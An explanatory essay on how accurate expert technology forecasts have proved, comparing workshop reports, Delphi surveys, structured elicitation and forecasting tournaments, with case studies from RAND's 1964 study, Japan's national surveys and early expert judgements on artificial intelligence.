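# Expert workshop reports on speculative technologies: how accurate they were, compared with Delphi surveys, structured elicitation and forecasting tournaments

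## The ways of asking experts, and how to check their old answers

Technology forecasting means trying to predict what a new machine, material or technique will be able to do, when it will arrive and how widely people will adopt it. It became an organised activity after the Second World War. In 1945 a committee chaired by the engineer Theodore von Karman surveyed wartime technology for the US Army Air Forces and suggested what to research next. The National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) calls that survey, *Toward New Horizons*, arguably the beginning of the modern practice. Governments have since asked specialists in artificial intelligence, gene technology and nanotechnology similar questions, often when the technology barely existed and there was little to measure.

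People seldom check how experts' answers turned out. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser 2019), written for the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), examines past attempts to forecast ten or more years ahead. Muehlhauser found no sign that anyone involved in even the best-known attempts had ever checked the results.

### Four formats

The least structured format is the expert workshop report, which summarises what invited experts said or agreed at one or more meetings. The organisers choose the experts, who talk face to face and know who holds which opinion, and nobody scores them afterwards. The report is written in prose, sometimes with a list of priorities or a rough timetable. The National Research Council committee describes several weaknesses of open discussion. A forceful person can sway the others, irrelevant talk can influence the forecast, and the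 wish to agree can suppress criticism.

A workshop report can be mistaken for a consensus report, which a named group issues as its shared view, whether or not its members met in a workshop. At the US National Academies, which advise on science and technology, workshop proceedings record what happened in the room and carry no collective view. Reviewers must point out any statement that a reader could mistake for one. A consensus study takes longer. Staff of the National Academies and the sponsors agree on a written statement of the questions before anyone picks the committee. According to the National Academies (2016), the committee drafts its findings in closed meetings to avoid outside influence. Outside experts then review both kinds of document and send anonymous comments. The Academies tell them to judge whether the evidence and arguments are sound, not whether they agree with the conclusions.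 This process can catch badly supported claims, but it doesn't include scoring predictions against what later happens.

A Delphi survey replaces the meeting with an anonymous questionnaire, repeated over two or more rounds, and the organisers show each expert the group's earlier answers before the next round. Researchers at RAND, a US research organisation that worked for the Air Force, developed it in the late 1940s and early 1950s. The organisers pick the panel by hand, nobody scores the members, and the result is a statistic such as a median date or the percentage who agree. *RAND Methodological Guidance for Conducting and Critically Appraising Delphi Panels* (Khodyakov, Grant and colleagues, 2023) notes that a small chosen panel represents no wider population, that critics have found the results hard to replicate, and that extra rounds can push dissenters to agree just to finish. Readers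 can tell little from the name "Delphi" alone about what the experts did, because many "modified" Delphi studies, especially in medicine, add a meeting between rounds and so give up some of the anonymity.

Structured expert elicitation is a fixed procedure in which experts give ranges of values with probabilities attached, and the organisers combine these by a rule into a probability distribution that they can use in a model. *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols* (Soares, Colson and colleagues, 2024) compares five such procedures used in health care, which differ mainly in how much the experts interact. In the Sheffield framework, each expert works alone with a facilitator, and then the group meets to agree on one answer. In Cooke's classical method, the experts need not meet. They answer test questions whose answers the organisers already know, and those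 who do well get more weight. The European Food Safety Authority's procedure is a Delphi survey with probability distributions as answers, so structured elicitation and Delphi surveys overlap.

A forecasting tournament is a contest in which people give probabilities for dated questions and organisers score them once the answers are known. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) stresses that individuals, teams and algorithms can all compete on the same terms. A tournament produces a probability for each question and a track record for each entrant. *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions* (Mellers, 2015) reports that the winners of a tournament series sponsored by the US intelligence community put their best performers, whom they called superforecasters, together in teams each year. The teams stayed highly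 accurate over hundreds of questions two years running, even though one would expect some members to have been merely lucky the year before and to slip back. Muehlhauser points out that most questions in that project looked one to six months ahead, so its results bear only weakly on a technology twenty years away.

### Five kinds of judgement

In any of these formats, experts may offer five kinds of judgement, and one page can contain all five. Suppose a panel meets in 2030 to discuss kidneys grown in a laboratory. Its members might judge whether surgeons will ever implant one in a patient, when the first operation will take place, and how large the effect will be (a third of all transplants by 2045, say). They might also judge how dangerous the kidneys are, perhaps that one recipient in fifty will develop a tumour, and what should be done, for instance that governments should license the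 clinics.

People who are good at predicting whether something will happen aren't necessarily good at predicting when. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, 2013) found that expert forecasts had the highest share of predicted events that eventually happened, while forecasts from quantitative methods were the most accurate about dates. So an expert panel may deserve more trust about whether something will happen than about when.

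The size of a technology's effect depends on prices, laws and demand as well as on engineering. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, deliberately left it out of their grading. They counted a forecast for 2020 as true if anyone in the world had by then built a complete system and proved it in tests, put it on sale, or used it even experimentally, whether or not any army had bought it in quantity.

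Claims about danger are harder to check. A probability for a particular harm by a particular date can be tested, although many years without the harm prove little if it is rare. A vague warning of "serious risks" cannot be tested at all. Recommendations are neither true nor false, but a later reader can check the facts they rested on and what happened where somebody followed them. The National Academies ask reviewers of consensus reports to check that the report acknowledges, with reasons, when a conclusion rests mainly on value judgements or the committee's collective opinion. Separating such conclusions from the rest also helps when checking old reports that don't identify them.

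### Checking an old report

Checking old forecasts starts with finding claims about the future that have a date and a test an outsider could apply later. Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, did this for Open Philanthropy with 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000. The team extracted 769 forecasts and required each to have a clear horizon of at least ten years, a due date already past, an identifiable method, and wording specific enough to analyse. Of these, 761 met all four conditions. That high share probably makes the documents look more precise than they were, because a sentence has to look like a forecast before anyone extracts it. Reporting the discards still matters, because dropping unclear claims without saying so makes a vague report look specific.

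Finding out what had happened was the bigger obstacle. The researchers wanted two independent sources for each claim, and a senior analyst reviewed their work. They could resolve only 435 claims, or 57%, because they lacked time or evidence for the rest. Even precise claims can be hard to check, because the matching statistics may no longer exist. One forecast from 1967 gave the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000, but one of the two sources the researchers found counted people aged 15 and over.

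Mullins then counted a forecast as realised if the event had happened, and as successful only if it happened within 30% of the forecast's span on either side of the forecast date. A forecast made in 1990 for 2000 succeeded if the event came between 1997 and 2003. For a forecast made in 1970 for 2000, the window would be a generous 1991 to 2009. Even so, only 152 of the 435 settled forecasts succeeded, about 35%. Depending on how the 326 unsettled forecasts turned out, the share of successes among all 761 could be anywhere between 20% and 63%.

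The realisation rate is a looser measure that makes forecasts look more accurate. It is the share of forecast developments later judged to have happened, fully or in part, so it depends on the rule for partial credit. Kott and Perconti took 81 forecasts about warfare in 2020 from five sources of the 1990s, one of them a novel, and had between four and ten experts grade each. The average grade was 0.76. The rate was 0.81 when they counted every forecast that was at least half true, and 0.89 when they counted every forecast that pointed to a line of research still active and advancing. None of these figures accounts for technologies that arrived without being forecast, which Kott and Perconti call a far more profound limitation than the subjectivity of the grading.

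A forecasting record also depends on how hard the forecasts were. Anyone can build a fine record by predicting, as in one of Muehlhauser's examples, that the world will have more than five billion people in ten years' time. The remedy is to compare the forecasts with a baseline, an easy way of answering the same questions. The simplest baseline is that nothing will change by the date in question. Another is trend extrapolation, which continues the past rate of change. If the price of a component has halved every four years, the baseline is another halving in the next four, and a panel of experts adds something only if it does better than that. Extrapolation fails when the forces behind the trend change, as the National Research Council committee warns, and a technology that barely exists has no trend to continue.

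Random guessing can also serve as a baseline if the question has a fixed set of answers. The psychologist Philip Tetlock wrote his tournament questions that way, so a random guess had one chance in two of being right on a yes-or-no question and one in three on whether a figure would rise, fall or stay the same. Mullins also compared open-ended forecasts with random guesses, and every method did better. Muehlhauser, who commissioned the study, did not find that baseline convincing, and it is hard to say what a random guess about the arrival date of a space telescope would be.

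### Scoring probabilities

When forecasters give probabilities, a checker can measure their accuracy more finely. The Brier score is the squared gap between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. If one forecaster gives an event 70%, another gives it 30%, and it happens, their scores are 0.09 (0.3 squared) and 0.49 (0.7 squared). A forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. One score is weak evidence, since unlikely things do happen, so checkers average over many resolved questions, meaning those whose answers are now known.

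Because the score squares the gap, forecasters get the best expected score by announcing the probability they believe. A forecaster who believes the probability is *p* and announces *q* has an expected score of *p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*², which simplifies to (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*). The announcement affects only the first term, which is zero only when *q* equals *p*. Someone who believes 70% and says 90% to sound decisive should expect 0.25 instead of 0.21. Statisticians call a rule that rewards honest forecasts in this way proper. Muehlhauser notes that some long-range studies whose organisers planned a later check used rules that were not proper.

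Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives 70% to a hundred events, about seventy of them happen. Calibration alone doesn't make a forecast useful. A person who gives heads 50% on every coin toss is perfectly calibrated but tells us nothing about how any toss will land. For that reason, *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments* (Merkle and Hartman, 2018) uses methods that split the Brier score into parts, including one that reflects calibration and one that reflects discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to the things that happen than to the things that don't.

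Old reports rarely contain probabilities, so their calibration has to be inferred from their wording. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed a hundred technical innovations that they thought very likely by 2000. They wrote that a responsible person could argue for the "great likelihood" of each, and that they would probably agree in 90 to 95% of cases. A later panel of eight experts judged about 45% of the list accurate. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, concludes that Kahn and Wiener were hugely overconfident, but allows that "great likelihood" might have meant something nearer 65 to 90%. Treating the 90 to 95% figure as a probability of 92.5% for every item gives a Brier score of about 0.47, which is worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by assigning 50% to every item.

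### Three traps

Vague wording can fit almost any outcome. A 1964 study forecast that reliable weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988, and that a central data store with "wide access" would be in operation between 1971 and 1991. It is unclear how accurate weather forecasts must be to count as reliable, and the data store forecast came true in quite different decades depending on whether wide access means thousands, millions or billions of people. Mullins used a standard dictionary so that every researcher read a vague phrase the same way. Kott and Perconti threw out phrases such as "growing role of information" and turned hedged sentences of the form "X may be available by 2020 if research goes well" into the claim that X will be available by 2020. That makes grading possible, but it grades the forecasters on something slightly different from what they wrote. Tournaments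 avoid the problem from the start because entrants must give a number, as *Bringing probability judgments into policy debates via forecasting tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and Scoblic, 2017) explains.

People who grade old forecasts may have an interest in the result. Kott and Perconti, who concluded that long-range forecasts are accurate enough to guide spending on long-term research, were the chief scientist and the director of the US Army Research Laboratory, which does such research. Their ten graders were all senior civilian technologists employed by the Army. As a precaution, the graders worked separately and used only open literature. But where grades diverged, the researchers decided the final grade themselves instead of averaging, and gave special weight to the graders they thought most knowledgeable. The figure of 0.76 may well be fair, but it would be more convincing if someone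 with nothing at stake reached it too.

A scorer's personal stake in the results matters less when anyone can redo the scoring. On 1 January 2018, the roboticist Rodney Brooks published predictions with target dates, some as late as 2050, about self-driving cars, AI and spaceflight. He scores them himself every year. In *Predictions Scorecard*, Brooks (2019) promises to leave the original post unedited, including its typing errors, so readers can check his verdicts against the original text.

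The most awkward problem in checking old forecasts is that forecasts can change what happens. A warning may lead a government to pass a rule that prevents the harm, which makes the warning look like a false alarm. Vanston, in *Better Forecasts, Better Plans, Better Results*, argues that the best forecasts often fail to come true for this reason. Forecasts can also help make themselves come true by guiding investment. Moore's law, the projection that the number of transistors on a chip will keep doubling at a steady rate, looks like one of the great successes of trend extrapolation, but some of its accuracy came from Intel and other chip makers using it to set their research goals.

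A forecast can change the outcome by leading people to act on it, and no scoring rule corrects for that. A checker can find out who read the forecast and what they funded or banned because of it, and can look for a place where nobody acted on it. The National Research Council committee would rather judge a forecast by whether people made better decisions with it than they would have made without it. That is probably the right standard for advice to governments, but it is much harder to apply because the checker has to know what would have happened if nobody had asked the experts.

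## Delphi surveys, from RAND in the 1950s to Japan's later checks

RAND's researchers turned to questionnaires to get a group's judgement without the side effects of a meeting. According to *Delphi technique* (2007), they had been trying to quantify problems that did not yet have precise laws, and in the early 1950s "Project Delphi" studied how to use groups of experts most efficiently and reliably. In 1963, Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer described an early exercise in which they had asked seven specialists to take the place of a Soviet planner and estimate how many atomic bombs it would take to cut American munitions output by a set amount. The estimates ranged from 50 to 5,000 at first and from 167 to 360 by the end, but nobody could check whether any of them was right.

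Gordon and Helmer (1964), in *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, worried about forceful speakers and pressure to agree, as the National Research Council committee later did. They added that people dislike abandoning an opinion they have stated in public. Dalkey (1968), in *Experiments in Group Prediction*, listed the basic features of the Delphi survey, and Khodyakov (2023) gives nearly the same list.

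### One panel, four rounds

Gordon and Helmer set out to forecast the next fifty years in science, population, automation, space, war prevention and weapons. They approached about 150 people for six panels, and 82 answered at least one questionnaire. Of these, 35 worked at RAND and seven were RAND consultants, so about half the respondents had ties to the organisation running the study. Each panel received four questionnaires about two months apart, and an average of 14.5 people per panel answered each one.

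On the science panel, for example, the organisers asked the experts in the first round which inventions and breakthroughs were both urgently needed and feasible within fifty years. They merged the replies into a list of 49 items. In the second round, each expert spread probabilities over a series of time periods for every item, and the organisers worked out the year by which that expert thought the item had an even chance of happening. They then took the median, or middle answer, and the quartiles, which mark off the middle half of the answers. For reliable weather forecasts, the median was 1975 and the middle half of the answers ran from 1972 to 1988.

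The organisers thought the panel more or less agreed on ten of the 49 items. In the third round they announced those ten results and invited anyone who strongly disagreed to object. They also picked 17 of the other 39 items, reworded some, and asked for new dates. Anyone whose date fell outside the stated range had to explain why. In the fourth round the panel saw the majority view next to the minority's reasons and answered again.

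Only experts with outlying estimates had to write an explanation, so a busy expert could avoid the work by moving their estimate into the middle. Gordon and Helmer acknowledged that the feedback exerted social pressure, though they thought it milder than in a meeting. They also admitted that they should have pressed harder for the reasons behind minority opinions and let the panel criticise them, even if that took another round.

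The median date for popular use of drugs that alter personality moved from 2050 in the second round to 2000 in the third and 1983 in the fourth. The organisers could not say why, because both the wording and the panel's membership had changed between rounds. It is also unclear whether, or when, the forecast came true. Millions of people were taking antidepressants by the 1990s, but it is debatable whether those drugs change personality.

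On the repeated questions, the middle half of the answers typically shrank to about five eighths of its original width. The final range was still, on average, about as wide as the time between the survey and the median forecast date. For an event that the median expert expected in 2000, the middle half of the answers ran from roughly 1988 to 2024.

### How the 1964 forecasts turned out

Gordon and Helmer did not claim the predictions were reliable, but many are specific enough to check. The table lists some of the clearer ones.

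| Forecast | Median date | Middle half of answers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global satellite communication system | 1968 | 1967–1970 | Happened in 1969 |
| Simple, cheap fertility control, such as a pill | 1970 | 1970–1983 | Happened; the pill was on sale in the US from 1960 |
| Controlled thermonuclear (fusion) power | 1986 | 1980–2000 | No fusion power station yet |
| Control of regional weather at acceptable cost | 1990 | 1987–2000 | Has not happened |
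| General immunisation against bacterial and viral diseases | 1994 | 1983–2000 | Has not happened |
| Correction of some hereditary defects by modifying genes | 2000 | 1990–2010 | Happened about on time; doctors in Paris reported success in infants in 2000 |

The space panel did well on programmes that governments were already paying for. Its members agreed closely about the next fifteen years, which Gordon and Helmer attributed to firm timetables. Further out, the panel was badly wrong. It forecast a permanent base on the Moon and crewed flights past Mars and Venus before 1984, and people on Mars by 2000. None of this has happened. The gene forecast is more impressive, because in 1964 there was no programme to extrapolate from and no technique for altering genes in this way.

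The automation panel was first asked, among other things, when computers would become the most important source of intelligence on Earth. The organisers later replaced this with a question about when a machine would be able to understand a standard IQ test and score above 150, which is much easier to check. The median answer to the new question was 1995, then 1990 in the final round, when the middle half of the answers ran from 1984 to 2000. No machine came close until the language models of the 2020s, so the final round made the forecast worse by cutting off the later dates to narrow the range.

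The panel's population forecasts were less accurate than extrapolating past growth would have been. The median forecast was 4.3 billion people in 1984 and 5.1 billion in 2000, while the real figures were about 4.8 billion and a little over 6.1 billion. Gordon and Helmer noted that the panel's figures were well below what continued past growth would give. Growth at 2% a year, roughly the rate of the early 1960s, would have given about 4.7 billion and 6.4 billion, which is closer in both years. The experts had reasons to expect growth to slow, and it did, but decades later than they thought.

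In January 1964 the experts' median estimate of the chance of another major war was 10% within ten years and about 20% within twenty-five. No such war occurred, so these forecasts would have good Brier scores, 0.01 and 0.04, but two scores are too few to show much about the experts' accuracy.

### Sackman's attack and the dispute over consensus

Hundreds of Delphi studies followed, including one on artificial intelligence in 1973, but almost nobody examined the method critically. Harold Sackman of RAND did so in *Delphi Assessment* (Sackman, 1974), a report for the Air Force that became a book in 1975. He reviewed around 150 Delphi studies against professional standards for questionnaires and for experiments on people. He found vague questions, snap answers on complicated matters, and no agreed way of choosing experts, whose answers were in many cases indistinguishable from those of laymen.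 He wrote that Delphi produced "manipulated group suggestion rather than real consensus", and he wanted governments and companies to stop using it until experiments had established its principles.

Joseph Coates replied in 1975 that Sackman had missed the point, because Delphi was meant to reach considered judgement, not to produce scientific data. Peter Goldschmidt accepted that many Delphi studies were poor, but thought it a mistake to blame the technique for them. *The Utility of Long-Term Forecasting* (1977) defended long-range forecasts in general, because a forecast is useful if it helps planners tell avoidable uncertainty from unavoidable uncertainty.

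Sackman's criticisms of procedure are hard to answer, and several match faults that Gordon and Helmer had already admitted. He was more careful about accuracy than his recommendation suggests, writing that the results of most Delphi studies were probably unreliable but that he had only suggested this, not proved it. If a Delphi survey only helps people think, as Coates replied, then planners should not be given its dates and medians as forecasts, but they regularly are. Laboratory tests on questions with known answers could settle part of the argument, but not whether experts can predict the date of an invention twenty years ahead.

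The sociologist Christian Dayé made the complaint more precisely in *How to Train Your Oracle* (2018), a history of Delphi's early years. He describes how RAND's researchers first saw Delphi as a technique, then as a scientific method, and finally as a practical tool. He argues that these changes undermined its central assumption, that experts are coming to agree when their answers converge over the rounds. In his view, the assumption is not justified for the practical tool, which is the form most people still use.

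Estimates in a Delphi survey can converge without a consensus, which requires the experts to accept a conclusion, ideally for reasons they have weighed. An expert may move towards the median because another panellist gave a good reason, because the question has become clearer, or because they are tired of being an outlier. The published range looks the same in each case. This matters because, as *Disciplinary trends in the use of the Delphi method* observes, people often treat expert consensus as a form of evidence when they make predictions and decisions.

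### Japan's surveys

The largest body of Delphi forecasts comes from Japan, whose government has run a national survey about every five years since 1971. Each of the early surveys had two rounds and looked about thirty years ahead. Panels of specialists wrote a list of "topics", short descriptions of future achievements such as "Development of an HIV vaccine", and a much larger group judged how important each one was and when it would happen. The first survey had 644 topics and 2,482 responses, and the fifth, in 1992, had 1,149 topics. The National Institute of Science and Technology Policy (NISTEP) has been responsible for the surveys since then.

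Unusually, the organisers check how past topics turned out. For the ninth survey, at the end of 2009, twelve expert panels graded all the topics from the first five surveys as fully realised, partly realised or not realised. Yokoo (2011) reports in *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?* that about 70% had come true at least in part. Topics close to daily life, such as health care and the environment, came true more often than average, while transport and energy topics did so less often.

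Some of the successful forecasts described much of what the internet does, though nobody used the word "internet". In 1971 respondents expected a worldwide system for booking transport and hotels by 1980, and direct access to foreign databanks by 1987. Respondents in 1992 expected people to be searching libraries of text, film and television over a network by 2005.

NISTEP's *Contribution of Science and Technology to Future Society* (2010) presents the 70% as an estimate of how reliable experts' views are. Kerstin Cuhls, a German researcher who has worked with the Japanese team, rejects that use in *Shaping the Future* (2016). She calls it nonsense to evaluate such surveys as predictions, since their purpose is to get scientists, companies and officials to discuss the future and then change it. After the first survey, for example, ministries gave companies a clear signal to bet on the fax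 machine. When a government instead drops a project because priorities have changed, the topic counts as a failure although the survey may have achieved its purpose. This is a fair defence of running the surveys, but it also means that the 70% cannot support a claim about how well experts foresee things.

### What the 70% is made of

The figure also does not measure the accuracy of the forecast dates. The panels did not compare the forecast year with the actual one because, Yokoo explains, it is often difficult to say exactly when something was achieved. A topic from 1971 with a forecast date of 1980 would count as a success if it came true in 2005. The grading took place in 2009, 38 years after the first survey and 17 years after the fifth.

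"Partly realised" is a broad category that includes topics of which only some of the content came true, and topics that had come true from some points of view but not from others. The graders marked as partly realised in 2009 all thirteen of the 1992 topics that they thought had arrived more than five years early. One was that humanity would bring the Earth's heat budget into balance by using natural energy and suppressing the build-up of heat in the atmosphere. Another was that scientists would clarify the link between thought and the activity of neurons.

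The best test of the figure is to count only full realisation, the same number of years after each survey. The Institute for Future Engineering, a Japanese research body that has helped run the surveys, published those numbers in Japanese. They come from checks made between 1989 and 2009, about twenty years after each survey.

| Survey | Topics | Fully realised | Partly realised | Not realised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
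| First (1971) | 644 | 28% | 36% | 36% |
| Second (1977) | 656 | 21% | 63% | 16% |
| Third (1982) | 800 | 20% | 51% | 29% |
| Fourth (1987) | 1,071 | 16% | 55% | 29% |
| Fifth (1992) | 1,149 | 10% | 58% | 32% |

The fully realised share fell at every check, from 28% to 10%, while the combined share of full and partial successes stayed between 64% and 84%. In the fifth survey, about 85% of the successes were partial. Counting each partial success as half, as graders of forecasts often do, lowers the combined share to between 39% and 53%.

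The Institute for Future Engineering's *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* shows that the questions changed between surveys, so Japan's experts did not necessarily become worse at forecasting. The first survey consisted mostly of topics about developing a technology or putting it to practical use. Later ones had more topics about explaining a phenomenon or about widespread adoption. Graders tend to mark adoption topics as partly realised because adoption depends on society as well as engineering. Later surveys also had fewer easy topics. Respondents expected about 24% of the topics in the first survey to be realised in the short term, compared with under 2% in the fifth.

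Respondents in 1992 expected 46 life science topics to be realised after 2010, but the graders found 29 of them (63%) at least partly realised by the end of 2009. That is nearly the same as the 68% for all topics in the fifth survey. Either the experts were much too pessimistic about biology or the grade was too easy to earn, and probably both. In energy and space, only one or two topics with such late dates had arrived early, so the forecast dates were informative in some fields.

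For other topics, the forecast date kept moving later. In 1977 respondents expected techniques to stop cancer spreading through the body by 1993. They said 1999 or 2003 in 1982 (the topic appeared in two fields), 2002 or 2005 in 1987, and 2007 or 2011 in 1992. The ninth survey asked about a drug to do the same thing, and respondents expected it by 2023, with general use in clinics by 2032. For more than thirty years, the forecast date stayed roughly thirteen to twenty-one years away. Scoring that ignores dates does not capture this pattern, and it will count all the earlier forecasts as successes if such a drug arrives.

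Newer checks have used better evidence. The Institute for Future Engineering's *Survey on the status of realization of future science and technology* (2022) covered 1,596 topics, drawn from the sixth and seventh surveys and from those in the fifth that earlier graders had marked as not realised. Researchers first searched press releases and news articles for evidence, then sent an online questionnaire to NISTEP's network of experts about the topics this left unsettled, and finally had specialists review the results. The share realised was again about 70%, counting partial successes. Documentary evidence makes the new figure more trustworthy than the old one, but it still includes partial successes and doesn't measure timing. NISTEP, which had commissioned the work, published a report on the twenty-year record in August 2023, *Evaluation of long-term perspectives on S&T* (Kuroki and Yokoo,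 2023). No assessor independent of the surveys has yet repeated the exercise.

### Dolly and the minority

Experts in the sixth survey forecast that livestock would be cloned from somatic cells (body cells other than eggs or sperm) in 2015. In February 1997, just after the experts had filled in the questionnaire, scientists in Scotland announced Dolly, a sheep cloned from a cell of an adult ewe. Dolly had been born the previous July, before the experts made their forecast.

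Earlier panels had done better on related questions. Respondents in 1971 expected scientists to produce genetically identical laboratory animals from body cells by 2000, and researchers in Hawaii announced cloned mice in 1998. Twenty-six years after the 1971 survey, experts gave later dates, probably because so many attempts had failed in the meantime.

Yokoo regards the case as typical of a weakness in the method. The median gives only the middle answer. If six experts out of twenty say 1998 and the other fourteen say 2015, the median is 2015, just as if all twenty had said 2015. The published quartiles give the early group some weight, but a group smaller than a quarter of the panel can still be missing from the results. Yokoo doesn't report how many respondents gave an early date for livestock cloning, so the case shows that the median was wrong but not that a minority was right.

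Superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance, provide firmer evidence. In 1986 physicists discovered a class of them that works at much higher temperatures than any known before. Yokoo and Koshiba (2016), in *The 10th Science and Technology Foresight*, report that a Japanese survey a few months earlier had drawn comments suggesting that early success was possible, but the summary of majority opinion left them out.

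For that reason NISTEP based its analysis of the 2014 survey on the first round, before feedback had pulled the answers together, and ran a second round to see what difference it made. Of the 4,309 people who answered the first round, 1,933 answered the second. When Yokoo and Koshiba compared the two, the median date had moved for about a fifth of the topics, usually to two or three years later, and the range of answers had narrowed for about half. People who changed their date were more than twice as likely to move towards the most common answer as away from it, which either learning or conformity could explain. Dropout mattered more than feedback, since the first-round answers of people who stayed and people who dropped out differed by more than the results of the two rounds did. Around 60% of the answers came from people who rated their own expertise on the topic as low, so the word "expert"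 needs caution here.

Publishing the minority's answers would not have solved the problem by itself. In the 1964 study, a minority of respondents thought that people would one day communicate by telepathy. An official reading a survey in 1996 would have needed a reason to trust the early date for cloning over the late one, such as an account of the experiments behind it or a record of which experts had been right before. A Delphi survey can collect the experts' reasons, though Japan's mostly collected dates. Respondents are anonymous to protect them from pressure, but this also prevents outsiders from tracking how accurate each one has been.

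### A check with dates in it

Britain ran its own national Delphi survey in 1994 as part of the government's Technology Foresight Programme. Respondents expected about two thirds of the statements to come true by 2004, but Fredrik Brandes found in *The UK Technology Foresight Programme* (2009) that only a fraction of them had by 2006.

The British result looks far worse than Japan's, but probably much of the gap comes from the scoring. Brandes asked whether things had happened roughly when the experts said they would, while the Japanese graders asked whether they had happened at all, even partly, up to 38 years later. The statements differed too, so the two figures don't show that Japanese experts forecast better than British ones. The British result does fit the repeated postponements in Japan, the Moon base predicted for 1984, and Fye's finding that experts are better at saying whether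 something will happen than when. The experts got the dates wrong, and a ministry choosing projects in 1994 for the following ten years needed those dates.

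## Early expert judgements on artificial intelligence, 1955 to 1984

In August 1955 the mathematician John McCarthy and three colleagues drafted *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955). It asked the Rockefeller Foundation, a private funder, to support ten people for two months at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire. The group would work on making machines use language, form concepts, solve problems that only people could solve, and improve themselves. The four expected "a significant advance" on at least one of these if carefully chosen scientists worked on it together for a summer.

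That forecast gave a date, but it can't be tested because nobody defined a significant advance. It also came from people seeking funding. According to *Dartmouth workshop*, an official at the foundation was unsure whether it could fund such a visionary project. The foundation eventually paid a little over half of the amount requested.

Several participants attended only part of the 1956 Dartmouth workshop. KubeDojo's *The Summer AI Named Itself* lists only one substantial running program shown there, the Logic Theorist, which proved theorems in logic. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon arrived partway through with a working version, so the workshop didn't produce it. The forecast failed on any strict reading. History of Data Science's *Dartmouth Summer Research Project* quotes McCarthy as later saying he had believed that real progress would follow if everyone interested in the subject could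 get together and avoid distractions, but the problems turned out to need far more than that.

McCarthy and his colleagues also accepted in the proposal that computers might be too slow and small to simulate the higher functions of the brain, but they thought the main obstacle was that nobody could write programs that made full use of existing machines. The IBM 701, which one of the four had helped to design, had about nine kilobytes of memory. Programs that use language well today need more than a hundred thousand times as much. The founders were right that machines could use language, but it took longer than they expected. The proposal was based on the conjecture that language could be described precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. The programs that succeeded instead learned from enormous amounts of text.

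### Machine translation in 1966

American government agencies spent heavily on machine translation in the 1950s and early 1960s, mostly from Russian into English. In 1964 the agencies asked the National Academy of Sciences whether to continue, and it appointed the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee, or ALPAC. John Pierce of Bell Laboratories chaired the seven-member committee, which included linguists and computer scientists, some with experience of machine translation. In their 1966 consensus report, the members found that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation, that the country had no shortage of translators, and that useful machine translation was not in sight.

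For the next ten years that was mostly right. Michie (1973), in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, explains why with two sentences by the computer scientist Terry Winograd. In both, city councilmen refuse some women a permit for a demonstration, in one because "they" feared violence and in the other because "they" advocated revolution. To choose the right pronoun in a language such as French, a program has to know which group "they" means. That requires knowledge of politics, which no program of the 1960s had. There were exceptions for rough or narrow work. The US Air Force used the Systran system from 1970 to get the gist of Russian documents, and Canada began translating weather forecasts automatically in 1977.

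The committee recommended funding research in computational linguistics, the study of language by computer, and tools to help human translators. It did not say that machine translation was impossible, but readers mostly took away its negative conclusions, and American government funding for machine translation nearly disappeared for more than a decade. Free translation was available on the web by 1997, and by the late 2010s it was good enough for many everyday purposes. It is hard to say how much the cut delayed this, because the methods that eventually worked needed computers and digital text collections that didn't exist in 1966.

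### One mathematician's review

Britain's Science Research Council, the main funder of university science, was receiving more and more applications for AI research in the early 1970s. Its chairman, Sir Brian Flowers, asked for an independent opinion from James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician known for his work on fluids who had no background in AI. Lighthill spent two months reading and talking to researchers, and finished his report in July 1972. The council published it the following year. Lighthill stressed that it was only a "highly personal view", so it differs from reports written by a workshop or a consensus panel.

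The *Lighthill Report* (1973) divided the field into advanced automation, computer models of the brain and nervous system, and a "bridge" between them, labelled building robots. The bridge included most of the general research on problem solving, vision and language, which researchers usually tested on games or coloured blocks. Lighthill thought automation and brain modelling had made respectable progress, though less than people had hoped, and that the bridge had failed.

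Lighthill's main argument concerned the "combinatorial explosion". A program that has ten choices at each step of a ten-step plan faces ten billion possible plans, and as problems grow, the number of plans soon exceeds what even faster computers can search. Lighthill found that programs avoided this only when their programmers supplied a great deal of detailed human knowledge about one subject, and he concluded that their success would not carry over to other subjects. Even Winograd's admired program needed a large computer to hold a slow conversation in English about a tiny world of blocks.

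Lighthill expected that over the next 25 years automation would merge with engineering, and brain modelling with psychology and neurobiology, while work bridging the two would lose first its prestige and then its funding. He reported that people who had studied this work generally thought it unrealistic to expect, in the twentieth century, general systems that could learn while handling a large body of knowledge. But respected scientists had written to him that an all-purpose intelligence with knowledge on a human scale was possible in the 1980s, and that machines might exceed human intelligence by 2000. Lighthill refused to speculate beyond 2000 or to base any decision on such speculation.

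### The researchers' replies

The council printed Lighthill's report with four comments. Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at Sussex, wanted Lighthill's "bridge" category renamed "basic" research, because it had its own aim of finding the general principles of intelligent behaviour. He added that AI researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion for years, and that nobody could yet say how far or how soon they would overcome it. But he also wrote that most of Britain's basic AI work was about seven years behind the leading American laboratories, and that it would not be profitable to spend a million pounds on it at once.

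Christopher Longuet-Higgins of Edinburgh largely accepted Lighthill's criticism of the technology, but thought AI's real value lay in precise, testable theories of the mind. Roger Needham of Cambridge agreed with Lighthill and thought the label "artificial intelligence" covered such a mixture of activities that nobody could have a sensible policy for or against it.

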